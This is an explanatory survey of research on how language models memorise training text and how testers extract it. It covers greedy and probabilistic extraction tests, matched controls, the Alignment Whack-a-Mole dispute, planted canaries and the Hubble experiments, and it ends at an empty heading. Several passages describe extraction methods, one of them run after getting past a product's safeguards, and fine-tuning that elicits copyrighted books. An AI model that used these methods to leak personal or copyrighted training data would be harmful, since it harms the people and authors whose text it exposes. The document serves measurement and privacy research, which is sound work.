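# How far memorisation and data-extraction findings in language models generalise across models and tasks

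## Memorisation, extraction and what it takes for a finding to generalise

A language model is a program that learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, such as web pages, books and computer code. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) until it predicts that text well. Most of the text it then writes matches no particular document, but it occasionally reproduces a passage of its training data word for word. Researchers measure how often this happens, and under what conditions, mainly because the passages can contain personal details or copyrighted work. Their figures vary enormously, and people who quote them often apply them far beyond the models and texts they came from.

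Two results from 2026 show how far apart the figures can lie. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, nearly word for word, from Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after getting past the product's safeguards. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a filing in the copyright case that news publishers have brought against the company, reports 24 instances in which ChatGPT reproduced text from the publishers' articles word for word, in a sample of 20 million conversations, or 0.00012%. These were short passages, not whole articles: the filing gives the longest verbatim matches that experts identified as 29 and 43 words. (The publishers object to the sample: The New York Times' *Motion for Sanctions* (2026) asks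 the court to bar OpenAI from relying on it, on the ground that OpenAI failed to preserve output logs.)

Both results can be true because they measure different things. Ahmed and colleagues mostly picked books that earlier work had found heavily memorised in a different model, tried to extract as much of each as they could, and reported the result as a share of the book. OpenAI's expert counted what turned up while people used ChatGPT for their own purposes, and reported it as a share of conversations. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) calls these two quantities capability, which is how much training text a tester can make a model reproduce, and propensity, which is how much the model reproduces when nobody is trying to extract any. A model could contain a whole novel and almost never print a line of it because hardly anyone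 asks. A low rate in chat logs therefore doesn't cast doubt on the book result, which can't be used to predict that rate.

### How a model generates text

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Fifty tokens are roughly 37 English words. Given the text so far, a model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software around the model picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again.

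Greedy decoding picks the most probable next token, so a given prompt always produces the same output. Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can produce many outputs. A common variant, top-k sampling, draws only from the k most probable tokens (k = 40 in several of the studies here).

Whatever the rule, the chance of getting one exact continuation is the product of the chances of its tokens. For a 50-token continuation:

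P(continuation | prompt) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Here p₁ is the probability of the first token given the prompt, p₂ is the probability of the second token given the prompt and the first token, and so on. Their product is the generation probability. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, a tester can compute it without generating any text by running the whole passage through the model and multiplying these token probabilities.

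Training raises these probabilities for the training text. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, pointed out that a model would do best at its training task by memorising which token follows every passage in the training set. Large models memorise far less than that. OpenAI's GPT-2, the model they studied, predicted its training text only slightly better than new text on average, yet they recovered hundreds of training passages from it verbatim. A small average difference therefore doesn't rule out memorisation of particular passages.

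### Memorisation, extraction and regurgitation

A model has memorised a piece of training text when its parameters encode that text, so that the model gives it an unusually high probability. Extraction means getting the model to output memorised text by prompting it. Regurgitation means the model outputs memorised text, whether or not the user wanted it.

The word "specific" excludes general knowledge. Carlini and colleagues mention that GPT-2 completes a made-up San Francisco address with a correct zip code. The model has memorised the zip code in a sense, but many documents contain it, and the answer can't be traced to any particular one.

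Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) worked out these distinctions for lawyers in *The Files are in the Computer*. They define a text as memorised if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it from the model. Reconstruction, a fourth term they add, covers recovering the copy by any means, not only prompting. They place memorisation at the back end, since it happens during training and sits in the parameters, and extraction and regurgitation at the front end, since they depend on the prompt and on the system around the model.

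Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that training makes a model much better at producing some texts than others, and that a memorised article is in the model before anyone types a prompt. They are responding to the view that the person writing the prompt does the copying. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023 over articles that GPT-4 had reproduced, for example, the economist Tyler Cowen replied that one could find the same articles on a toothpick, given sufficiently contrived measuring and translating.

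Cowen's joke is a fair criticism of some prompts. Carlini and colleagues noticed that their definition of extraction counted any sentence as extractable, because a model will repeat a sentence when told to, so they used only short prompts. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, instead run the same procedure on similar text that was not in the model's training data, and claim memorisation only for text that scores above that baseline. A prompt that tells the model to repeat a sentence works equally well on both kinds of text, so it would not count as evidence of memorisation.

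A failed extraction proves much less than a successful one. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare the situation to Google Books, whose database holds scans of every page but permanently withholds some snippets, and one whole page in ten, from people searching it. With a language model, extraction can fail on a memorised passage because the prompt was too short, a filter blocked the output, or the decoding rule chose a wrong token early on. In each case, the tester sees the same result as if the model had never memorised the passage.

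### The standard test and its probabilistic version

Most published extraction rates come from one test. The tester splits 100 tokens of known training text into a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix, then has the model continue the prefix by greedy decoding. The passage counts as extracted if the model's next 50 tokens match the suffix exactly.

The 50-token minimum guards against counting coincidental matches as memorisation. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues looked for chance overlaps in news articles newer than the training data. Excluding direct quotations, they found none longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that length to be safe.

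This is a test of *discoverable* extraction, since the tester already holds the training text and uses part of it as the prompt. Nasr and colleagues distinguish it from extraction by an adversary who has no access to the training set and must find a prompt some other way. Before their paper, the two kinds of measurement gave very different results. Models completed roughly 1% of their training data when given true prefixes, while the best-known attack without them had verifiably recovered about 0.00001% of GPT-2's. Nasr and colleagues found that most of this gap arose because the attacks had produced far more training text than anyone could confirm by hand, so the lower figure understated what an outsider could extract.

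The standard test also misses passages that a model can reproduce. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, describe an example in the open model Pythia 12B. Greedy decoding got the first 36 tokens of the suffix right, but the true next token ranked second, so greedy decoding chose a different one and the output never returned to the original text. Under top-k sampling, the complete suffix had a probability of 16.2%, so a user would see it after about six tries on average. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *How much more extraction risk do we find when we count near-verbatim*, show a passage of *The Great Gatsby* that the standard test scores as a failure only because Llama 1 13B produces an ellipsis where the book has a full stop.

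Hayes and colleagues' remedy is to drop the yes-or-no answer and use the generation probability itself. If a suffix has probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The expression in brackets is the chance that one try fails. Raising it to the power n gives the chance that all n tries fail, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that at least one succeeds.

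Suppose a model gives every token of a 50-token suffix a probability of 0.9. The whole suffix has a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, and it takes about 580 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing it. At 0.99 per token, the suffix has a probability of about 0.6, and four tries are enough. A small difference per token can therefore determine whether an ordinary user could come across a passage or only a persistent tester would find it. The standard test doesn't detect this difference because it uses greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. A token with a probability of 0.9 or higher is always the most probable one, so greedy decoding produces both suffixes at the first attempt.

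Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues calculate that a suffix with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ tries, although even a probability that small can exceed the baseline for unseen prose and so be evidence of memorisation. They would therefore call text "extractable" only if it beats the baseline and the model will almost certainly produce it within a realistic number of queries.

### What one measurement covers

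The same paper breaks any extraction procedure into five parts:

1. the model;
2. the way of sampling, such as greedy decoding or top-k;
3. the choice of prompts for each passage;
4. the score, which measures how readily the model generates the passage (often the generation probability, sometimes a bare match or no match);
5. the counting rule, which decides from the score whether to claim memorisation.

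Changing any of them can greatly change the result, even for the same model and text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports the probability that Llama 2 70B generates one passage of *Orlando*. It is 0.000746 if only an exact match counts, and 0.408 if the output may differ by up to five tokens. By the formula above, a 95% chance of extracting the passage takes about 4,000 tries under the first criterion and six under the second, so whether the passage seems hard or easy to extract depends mostly on what counts as a match.

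A finding about some texts may not hold for others. If testers draw passages at random from a defined collection, they can use ordinary statistics to estimate the rate for the rest of that collection, but not for texts outside it. Hand-picked passages can show that something is possible, but they tell us little about how common it is. Ahmed and colleagues tested eleven copyrighted books, and most of their experiments recovered 10% or less.

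An extraction result for one model may not hold for another. Ahmed and colleagues extracted almost all of the *Harry Potter* book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 4.0% of it from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and they decline to treat this as a comparison of the two products because the settings differed. Results may also differ between a base model, trained only to predict text, and the chat model that a company makes from it. Barmina and colleagues tested only base models and warn against applying their results to chat models, because the later training could increase or decrease reproduction.

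How much text models reproduce also varies by task. Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, found that when chat models wrote explanations, three to ten times as much of the text overlapped with existing web pages as when they wrote fiction and other creative pieces.

Prompting a model with the opening of a training document does not always give the highest extraction rate. In Barmina and colleagues' tests, 9.0% to 13.6% of outputs contained a training passage of at least 50 tokens when the prompt was such an opening, and under 1% did when it was an everyday sentence. But the open model OLMo 3 32B, given no prompt at all, produced such passages in 41.4% of its outputs, mostly coding exercises and other code.

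Finally, findings depend on the conditions of use. A commercial product may refuse requests, filter its outputs or limit the length and number of prompts, but these restrictions do not apply to someone running downloaded parameters. Cooper and Grimmelmann note that such restrictions change how much memorised material users can extract without changing what the model has memorised. A finding about a product may therefore no longer hold after its operator changes a filter.

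Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues ran the standard test on OLMo 2 32B, an open base model, with 5,000 passages drawn at random from Wikipedia entries dated January 2021 to December 2023. The model completed 37 of them exactly, or 0.74%. The bounded claim is that this model, given 50 true tokens and decoded greedily, completes about 0.74% of Wikipedia passages from those years. Sampling error puts the rate for all such passages between about 0.5% and 1.0%.

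Looser wordings of this finding go beyond what the experiment measured. "OLMo 2 32B has memorised 0.74% of Wikipedia" omits the procedure, though repeated sampling or longer prefixes would very likely turn up more. "OLMo 2 32B has memorised 0.74% of its training data" includes web pages and code that the experiment didn't test. "Language models memorise less than 1% of their training data" extends the claim to every other model. "Less than 1% of what a chatbot writes is copied" changes the denominator from passages in the training data to passages in the output, so no measurement of the original quantity could support it.

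## Comparing training text with text the model never saw

A model's output can match its training data because the model memorised the passage, because the wording is predictable, or because the prompt supplied the words. Running the same procedure on similar text that the model can't have memorised helps to tell these explanations apart.

An instruction to repeat a text word for word is the extreme case of a prompt that supplies the words. Cooper and colleagues gave this instruction to OLMo 2 32B Instruct, the chat version of an open model, with the openings of 3,000 Wikipedia entries from its training data and 3,000 that appeared after its training data ends. The model copied 70.1% of the training entries exactly and 70.6% of the newer ones. Someone who tested only the training entries could have mistaken this copying from the prompt for a 70% extraction rate.

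A published test for memorisation can fail in the same way, by counting text the model never saw. In 2024 Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed counting a text as memorised if a computer search can find a prompt that has fewer tokens than the text and makes the model produce it. One of their examples is a line from the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky: "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take." Cooper and colleagues found a 14-token prompt that elicits this 17-token line from Llama 2 13B. They then tried a sentence of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson said during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after Meta trained the model. The search found a 22-token prompt for this 23-token sentence, so the rule counts it as memorised too.

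This demonstration is weaker than the repetition test. In 11 of 16 runs, prompts that the published code marked as successful failed to produce the text, so Cooper and colleagues used a looser rule that required an average probability of at least 0.9 per token. At that minimum, the model would produce a 23-token sentence in full only about 9% of the time. The prompt for Brunson's sentence also contained some of that sentence's words, unlike the prompt for Gretzky's. Schwarzschild and colleagues had also tested sentences from recent news articles and never found a prompt shorter than the sentence itself, though they ran this check only on a different family of models. One basketball quotation can't show how often the method goes wrong, but it does show that success on Gretzky's line isn't enough to conclude that Llama 2 memorised it. The model may well have memorised such a famous line anyway.

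### How a matched comparison works

Earlier studies sometimes ran their procedure on unseen text as an informal check. Cooper and colleagues turn that check into the rule that decides whether to claim memorisation:

1. Choose the candidates, which are the passages to test.
2. Choose the controls, which are passages that the model did not see in training but that resemble the candidates in source, format, length and anything else that could affect the score.
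3. Decide on an acceptable false-positive rate, meaning how often the test may flag a passage that the model never saw.
4. Run the same extraction procedure on the controls, and use their scores to set a threshold that matches the chosen rate.
5. Score each candidate in the same way, and claim memorisation only if its score is above the threshold.

They call this a conformal test, after a branch of statistics that works with the ranks of scores and so needs no assumption about how the scores are distributed. For a candidate and N controls, the conformal p-value is

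p = (1 + number of controls scoring at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1)

The tester claims memorisation if p is no larger than the chosen false-positive rate.

Suppose there are 19 controls and the tester accepts a false-positive rate of 10%. The score is the generation probability, and the three highest control scores are 0.03, 0.008 and 0.002. Only one control scores higher than a candidate at 0.02, so the candidate's p-value is (1 + 1)/20 = 0.10, and the tester claims memorisation. Two controls score higher than a candidate at 0.005, so its p-value is (2 + 1)/20 = 0.15, and the tester makes no claim. The threshold is therefore 0.008, the second-highest control score, and a candidate must exceed it because ties count against the candidate.

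The guarantee depends only on ranks. If a candidate were a non-member chosen the same way as the controls, its score would be equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It would land in the top two by chance 2 times in 20, the 10% rate the tester accepted. "Repeat after me" prompts need no special rule, because they raise the threshold along with the candidates' scores.

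The number of controls limits how strict a tester can be. With 19 controls, p can never fall below 1/20, so a tester who wanted a 1% false-positive rate could never claim memorisation. A 1% rate requires at least 99 controls.

### Why short matches mislead

Cooper and colleagues applied the test to the base model OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. Their candidates were the 5,000 Wikipedia passages from 2021 to 2023 on which the model scored 0.74% in the standard test. Their controls were 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024, after the training data ends. They used 50-token prefixes and tested suffixes of 10 and 50 tokens.

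| | 10-token suffix | 50-token suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Training passages completed exactly (greedy decoding) | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive floor (greedy decoding) | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Probability threshold for a 0.1% false-positive rate | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Estimated memorisation rate at that threshold | 1.06% | 2.64% |

The false-positive floor is the rate at which the test flags text that the model can't have memorised. With 10-token suffixes, it equals about 24% of the apparent extraction rate, so a tester without controls would have counted as memorised many completions that predictability can explain. With 50-token suffixes, the floor is only 0.04%. That figure comes from a single control that the model completed (the formula adds one to both the matches and the total, so one match in 5,000 counts as 2/5,001), and even that control turned out to contain text from before the cutoff.

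These results support the field's 50-token minimum, which Nasr and colleagues had derived from the longest chance overlaps in recent news, but there is no sharp cutoff. The model predicts a single-token suffix correctly for 65% of training passages and 58% of unseen ones, and the rate for unseen passages falls steadily as suffixes get longer. A minimum length is a convenient substitute for running controls. With controls, even a 10-token match can count as evidence of memorisation, but keeping the false-positive rate at 0.1% requires the model to generate those 10 tokens with at least 95% probability.

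For a 50-token suffix, a probability above about one in 110,000 is enough to count as memorised, because the model almost never gives unseen text a probability that high. The last row of the table is the share of training passages above each threshold minus the false-positive rate. Longer suffixes now show more memorisation than short ones, and the estimate of 2.64% is more than three times what the standard test found on the same passages. A matched comparison can therefore raise a reported rate, here because it counts passages that greedy decoding fails to complete but that are still far more probable than unseen prose.

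### Memorised text that nobody could extract

A question about one particular book needs a different design because there is no larger population to draw passages from. Cooper and colleagues took four books from Books3, a collection Meta used to train its Llama models, and paired each with a book the same author published after Llama 3.1's training cutoff. For example, they paired Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code* with *The Secret of Secrets* (2025). They computed the probability that Llama 3.1 70B generates each 50-token stretch of both books in each pair, given the 50 tokens before it, and used the highest probability in the newer book as the threshold for the older one. Neighbouring stretches share most of their text, so the ranking argument doesn't apply and the threshold has no stated false-positive rate.

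By this measure the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of Suzanne Collins's *The Hunger Games* and 31.3% of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. It had memorised almost none of Joseph Finder's thriller *Killer Instinct*, with only one stretch passing the test, even though that book was also in the training data.

The percentages are fairly robust, even though the thresholds are tiny, between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. When Cooper and colleagues required scores 100,000 times higher than the threshold, *The Da Vinci Code* still came to 55.6%.

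But at a thousand queries per second, a 95% chance of seeing a stretch with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore revise the definition of extractable memorisation. Under the new definition, a tester fixes a number of queries n and a small tolerated chance of failure δ, and calls a passage extractably memorised if it meets both of these conditions:

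- its score is above the threshold from a matched comparison;
- a fixed procedure generates it within n queries with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

With n = 100,000 and δ = 5%, a passage needs a probability of about 0.00003 per try. In *The Da Vinci Code*, 12.3% of the text meets that threshold verbatim, or 18.7% if the output may differ by up to five tokens. A further 56% of the book is memorised in the sense that the model gives it a higher probability than any comparable unseen prose, but no realistic amount of sampling would produce it. The combined figure of 68.5% is relevant to whether the model's parameters encode the book, and the 12.3% to how much of it someone could extract.

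The lower figure assumes an illustrative budget of 100,000 queries for each passage, and every prompt is 50 tokens of the real text, so a person who doesn't own the book couldn't obtain an eighth of it this way. But random sampling isn't the most efficient method. A systematic search through the most probable continuations, using about as much compute as 20 samples per passage, recovered 10.4% of the book verbatim. That included 1.8% of the book that sampling would not reach within 100,000 tries, which is why the definition allows any procedure that uses comparable compute.

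### Where the comparison can go wrong

The test depends on well-matched controls. If the controls are less predictable than the candidates for some reason unrelated to training, the threshold comes out too low and the tester overstates memorisation. Mismatched non-members have undermined many tests of membership inference for the same reason. Sometimes no good match exists. The Sherlock Holmes stories are almost certainly in every large model's training data, and there will be no new ones by Arthur Conan Doyle to use as controls. A tester could use recent mysteries by other authors instead, but would then learn only that the Holmes stories are more predictable to the model than those mysteries.

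Contaminated controls cause the opposite error. A text published after the cutoff can quote older text that the model did see. For example, Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping* (2025), the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". If the model has memorised the quotation, the passage's high score raises the threshold and hides real memorisation. Cooper and colleagues removed such quotations from the control books by hand. They also found older text in 12 of the 5,000 Wikipedia controls. At the strictest false-positive rate that 5,000 controls allow, about 0.02%, removing those 12 raised the estimated memorisation rate from 0.44% to 3.06%. Because so few passages can change a very strict estimate this much, there is good reason to check whether someone has read the highest-scoring controls behind it.

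The false-positive guarantee covers only one candidate at a time, so a tester who ran 5,000 unseen passages at a rate of 0.1% should expect about five false positives. The guaranteed rate is also an average over possible sets of controls. With 5,000 controls and a nominal rate of 0.1%, the actual rate for a given set will usually lie between 0.03% and 0.2%.

Finally, the test provides no information about what it misses, so the resulting rates are lower bounds on what the model has memorised.

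### Can a model complete text it never saw?

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, question whether a model that completes a passage must have been trained on it. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, prompted them with the first 25 tokens of training documents, and collected the sequences for which the models produced the next 25 tokens exactly. They then deleted every exact copy of those sequences from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of the deleted sequences.

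Cooper and colleagues reply that the training data still contained near-duplicates of the deleted text, which might differ by only a comma or a word. They count a near-duplicate as training text, so in their view a model that completes one has memorised it.

The experiment largely supports this. When Liu and colleagues also deleted text that overlapped only partly with the sequences, the share of sequences that the new models completed fell to about 1%. They attribute the remaining completions to near-duplicates, shorter overlaps and text that is easy to predict, such as counting. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeats the deletion experiment on the small open model OLMo 2 1B, notes that software licences and other boilerplate were especially common among the completed texts. Licence notices circulate in many versions that differ by a year or a name, so deleting one exact wording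 leaves many near-copies in the training data.

The two sides therefore disagree less about what models do than about what "in the training data" means. Liu and colleagues criticise the common rule that a text is a member if it shares a run of n tokens with the training data. They argue that no single value of n works, and support this by fine-tuning models on data that contains no such run from a chosen text. The models still learned to complete the text, in some cases after training on much shorter fragments of it. The reply about near-duplicates is weaker here, since scattered short fragments aren't a near-copy of anything. But building such a dataset requires already having the whole text, so someone could use this method to cheat a membership rule, but it is unlikely to explain what ordinary models reproduce.

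A long verbatim completion is still good evidence that a model trained on the passage in some form. It is much weaker evidence that the model trained on a particular document or one owner's copy, which may be the question in a dispute over where a developer got its data.

### The dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*

The lack of a matched comparison is central to an argument about copyrighted books. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 reproduced up to 85–90% of some books after being fine-tuned to expand plot summaries into full prose. The prompts were summaries of passages from 81 books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone led the models to reproduce text by more than 30 other authors, which suggests that they had memorised it during their original training.

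The main measure is a coverage score, the share of a book's words that fall within a run of five or more words matching text in any of the model's outputs. The model generated 100 outputs for each passage.

Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, considers this score invalid. Its minimum match of five words is far below the usual minimum of about 37. The outputs for each book add up to roughly 100 times its length, which gives many opportunities for short matches, and a phrase that matches once counts everywhere it occurs in the book. The prompts may also reveal some of the book's text, because each summary is about half as long as its passage and gives the names and events in their original order. The study behind the score discounts five-word runs that appear in the prompt, but a model could still rearrange the summary's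 words into a phrase from the book. Running the whole procedure on books newer than the models would have measured both effects, but the study did not do this. Cooper also notes that in 24 of the 243 book-model pairs, coverage was between 20% and 51% although no single output matched its passage for more than 20 words.

Cooper accepts the long matches as genuine extraction. The longest are more than 460 words, and no model could reconstruct hundreds of words in the right order from a summary.

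A different version of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* from the one Cooper quotes contains analyses that bear on these objections. For the models fine-tuned on Murakami, average coverage was 48.5%, but 76.6% of the covered words were in runs of only five to nine words, and 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. The models therefore reproduced roughly 3% of the text in runs of at least 50 words, and under 6% in runs of at least 20. Some books were far above that average. GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of 50 words or more, which is strong evidence even by a strict standard.

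In the same version, Liu and colleagues estimate how much coverage arises by chance. They compared the fine-tuned models' outputs for one book with the text of an unrelated book, and found average coverage of 11.1%. That is well below 48.5%, but above the 7.4% that GPT-4o scored before fine-tuning, when its outputs were compared with the books it was asked to write about. Fine-tuning on novels may therefore produce more short matches whether or not the model has memorised the book. This check can't detect whether prompts leaked a book's wording, because the prompts described a different book from the one used for comparison. Liu and colleagues tested for leakage by checking whether summaries that shared more words with their passages led to longer matches, and found almost no correlation. However, they used only the longest match for each passage, while Cooper's objection concerns the short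 ones. A test on newer books would still be needed to settle how much of the 48.5% comes from memorisation.

The two sides also disagree about whether the outputs could replace the books. Liu and colleagues suggest that they could, and that users could obtain the outputs with little effort. Cooper estimates that generating the GPT-4o outputs alone cost about $11,500, or about $140 per book, for fragments scattered through other text. Anyone repeating this would need the book itself to write the summaries and put the fragments in order.

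## Experiments that plant text in the training data

A matched comparison depends on finding unseen text that closely resembles the candidates. Researchers who train a model themselves can create the match by collecting a set of texts, choosing at random which ones to insert into the training data and how many times, and holding back the rest as non-members. Apart from the insertions, the two groups then differ only by chance.

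Random insertion also shows what causes memorisation. In ordinary training data, texts that occur often tend to differ from rare ones in other ways. A software licence, for example, is both heavily repeated and formulaic, so if a finished model recites it, an observer can't tell how much each property contributed. When experimenters set the number of copies at random, formulaic texts are as likely as unusual ones to get a hundred copies. Any consistent difference in memorisation between texts with many copies and texts with few must then come from the copying.

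Most of these experiments also use a control model trained on the same data without the insertions, because a model can sometimes complete text that its training data didn't contain verbatim. This happened in the deletion experiment in *Train Once, Answer All*.

A control model isn't sufficient on its own, since inserting some texts also changes how well a model predicts related ones. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured this side effect. They repeated the last stage of the base training of OLMo 2 1B with the same 50 billion tokens in the same order, except that they swapped in one document from each of 7,814 matched pairs. A coin flip decided which one. The developer's own run served as the control. For each document they calculated a gain, which is its average log-probability per token in the new model minus that in the control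 (a gain of 0.01 makes each token about 1% more probable). Then:

effect of training on a document = gain of that document − gain of its held-out partner

Research papers that neither model had trained on gained 0.042 per token because the new model had trained on many similar papers. Training on a particular paper added only a further 0.023. Someone who compared the two models only on the inserted papers would have attributed the whole gain to memorisation.

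### Planted secrets

Carlini, Liu and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *The Secret Sharer* (2018), with planted secrets that researchers now call canaries. A tester inserts a made-up record that contains a random secret, such as a number, and trains the model. The tester then ranks all possible secrets by the probability that the model gives each of them. If the true secret ranks r-th among N candidates, its exposure is

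log₂ N − log₂ r

A four-digit code has 10,000 candidates, so its exposure is about 13.3 if it ranks first and 1 if it ranks 5,000th, which is roughly the rank expected by chance. Exposure can detect slight memorisation of a secret long before the model would output it. But even a secret that ranks first may not appear under greedy decoding. Carlini, Liu and colleagues also used the method on Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails.

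Planting secrets in training data gives a clean measurement of memorisation, but the result may not apply to other records. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) fine-tuned the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b to classify bank customers' queries, and planted 64 records with four-digit codes in the training data (*Unmasking the Secret Code*). The model always had to write the code in its answer. In one version of the training data, the customer's message also contained the code, and in another, "[redacted]" replaced the code in the message.

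With redacted messages, median exposure reached its maximum by 16 copies of each record. With visible codes, it was still below 1.2 after 64 copies when testers hid the code and asked the model for it. The model had learned to copy the code from the message, and when testers substituted a different code, it copied that one every time. An audit that planted only visible codes could therefore find almost no memorisation, even if the model would memorise other secrets after a few repetitions in the same training run.

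A planted record's exposure can also depend on how often the other planted records appear. Codes that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.4 when every planted record appeared four times, but reached the maximum when some of the other records appeared more often. Schwarzschild and colleagues recommend checking whether a result holds under such changes before applying it to real records.

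### The Hubble models

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *HUBBLE*, planted a much wider range of text. Their main experiment used eight base models in matched pairs. In each pair, the standard model was trained on English web text and the perturbed model on the same text with insertions. The models have 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens.

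| Inserted text | Test for memorisation |
|---|---|
| Passages from popular books, obscure books and recent Wikipedia articles | Probability of the passage; exact continuation |
| One of two sentences with the same meaning | Whether the model gives the inserted wording a higher probability |
| Biographies of invented people, and of applicants to the European Court of Human Rights | Supplying a missing personal detail |
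| Chats by people who were acting out a written persona | Matching the username to the persona |
| Questions with answers from seven benchmarks | Accuracy on those questions |

Wei and colleagues randomly assigned each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies, with fewer possible counts for the smaller collections. To keep the counts accurate, they removed 7,540 web documents that overlapped with the planted text. Together, the insertions made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one.

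On nearly every test, the same number of copies led to weaker memorisation in models trained on 500 billion tokens than in those trained on 100 billion. Wei and colleagues conclude that memorisation depends on how often a text occurs relative to the size of the corpus, and they recommend diluting sensitive text with more data. The experiment establishes the direction of this effect, but not that five times as many copies in a corpus five times as large would produce equal memorisation, since the larger corpus also means a longer training run and wider gaps between copies.

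Model size had an even more consistent effect. At the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised more than the 1-billion-parameter model on every task. Among three models with about 1.2 billion parameters each, those with more layers memorised slightly more.

Wei and colleagues also checked whether planting so many texts in one run had distorted the results. They trained three more models, each with only one category of planted text (copyright, privacy or benchmark), and these matched the combined model on the corresponding tests. This doesn't contradict the OpenAI result, because the check compared broad categories of text, and a heavily repeated record could still affect other records in its own category.

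### Where the type of text or test changed the result

Two of the benchmarks couldn't test dilution properly. ELLie, which tests whether a model understands sentences with words left out, contains groups of questions about the same sentence. The random draw gave questions in the same group different numbers of copies, so perturbed models scored above 50% even on questions with no copies, while standard models scored close to zero. On MUNCH, a test of metaphors, every model scored above 96%, which left little room for memorisation to raise the score.

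The models memorised the chats but mostly failed to link them to the personas behind them. Given a username and ten personas, they chose the right persona about as often as chance. When asked instead to pick the username for a given persona, the best model was right 34% of the time after training on 64 copies, compared with 10% for guessing. A tester who ran only the first test would have concluded that the model didn't leak the personas.

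Recall of memorised benchmark answers also depended on the question's format. In WinoGrande, the task is to choose which of two nouns fits a gap in a sentence. Models trained on WinoGrande questions in one format did worse on the same questions in another format than on questions they had never trained on. Models trained on paraphrased questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, scored no better than chance on the originals.

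Personal details were more robust to paraphrasing. When the 8-billion-parameter model was trained on paraphrased biographies, testers who knew all but one detail about a person could pick out the missing detail 89% of the time, compared with 100% after training on exact copies. Testers who knew only the name did better against the model trained on paraphrases. But given only a name, the models could reproduce email addresses and not the random identification numbers in the same biographies, although they completed those numbers when given the preceding text.

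For book and Wikipedia passages, the number of copies that seemed necessary for memorisation depended on how it was measured. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus, four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably raised its probability, but exact continuations became more common only at 16 copies. The larger models memorised popular books only slightly more than less popular ones, and the smaller models showed no difference, even though the web quotes and discusses popular books more.

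### When in training the text appears

To test timing separately, Wei and colleagues trained six 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and inserted the text during only one part of the run. The final model had not memorised the text when all copies fell in the first quarter, but it memorised more when they all fell in the last quarter than when they were spread over the whole run. They therefore advise developers to put sensitive data early in training.

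Later experiments suggest that this advice depends on the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model. Developers usually lower the rate as training proceeds, so a text seen late changes the model less, although the model also has less time to forget it. To separate these effects, Schwarzschild and colleagues planted each code eight times in gpt-oss-20b and compared a constant learning rate with a falling one. With the constant rate, median exposure was 3.7 for codes in the first fifth of training and 13.3, the maximum, for codes in the last fifth. With the falling rate, the order reversed, to 8.8 for early codes and 1.3 for late ones.

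In the OLMo experiment, Banaei and colleagues found that documents inserted near the start of training gained 0.084 per token at first and kept 21% of that to the end. Documents inserted near the end gained only 0.022 but kept 82%. The early documents' larger gain and greater forgetting almost cancelled out, so both groups finished at about 0.018. Testing only the final model would not have shown that most of the early trace had disappeared.

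The learning rate fell to zero in the OLMo run but only to a tenth of its peak in the Hubble runs. Late texts could therefore still change the Hubble models substantially, which may explain why those models memorised them best. None of these experiments tests that explanation directly. A developer who wants to use timing as a safeguard would need to test whether it works with their own learning-rate schedule.

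### How many copies it takes

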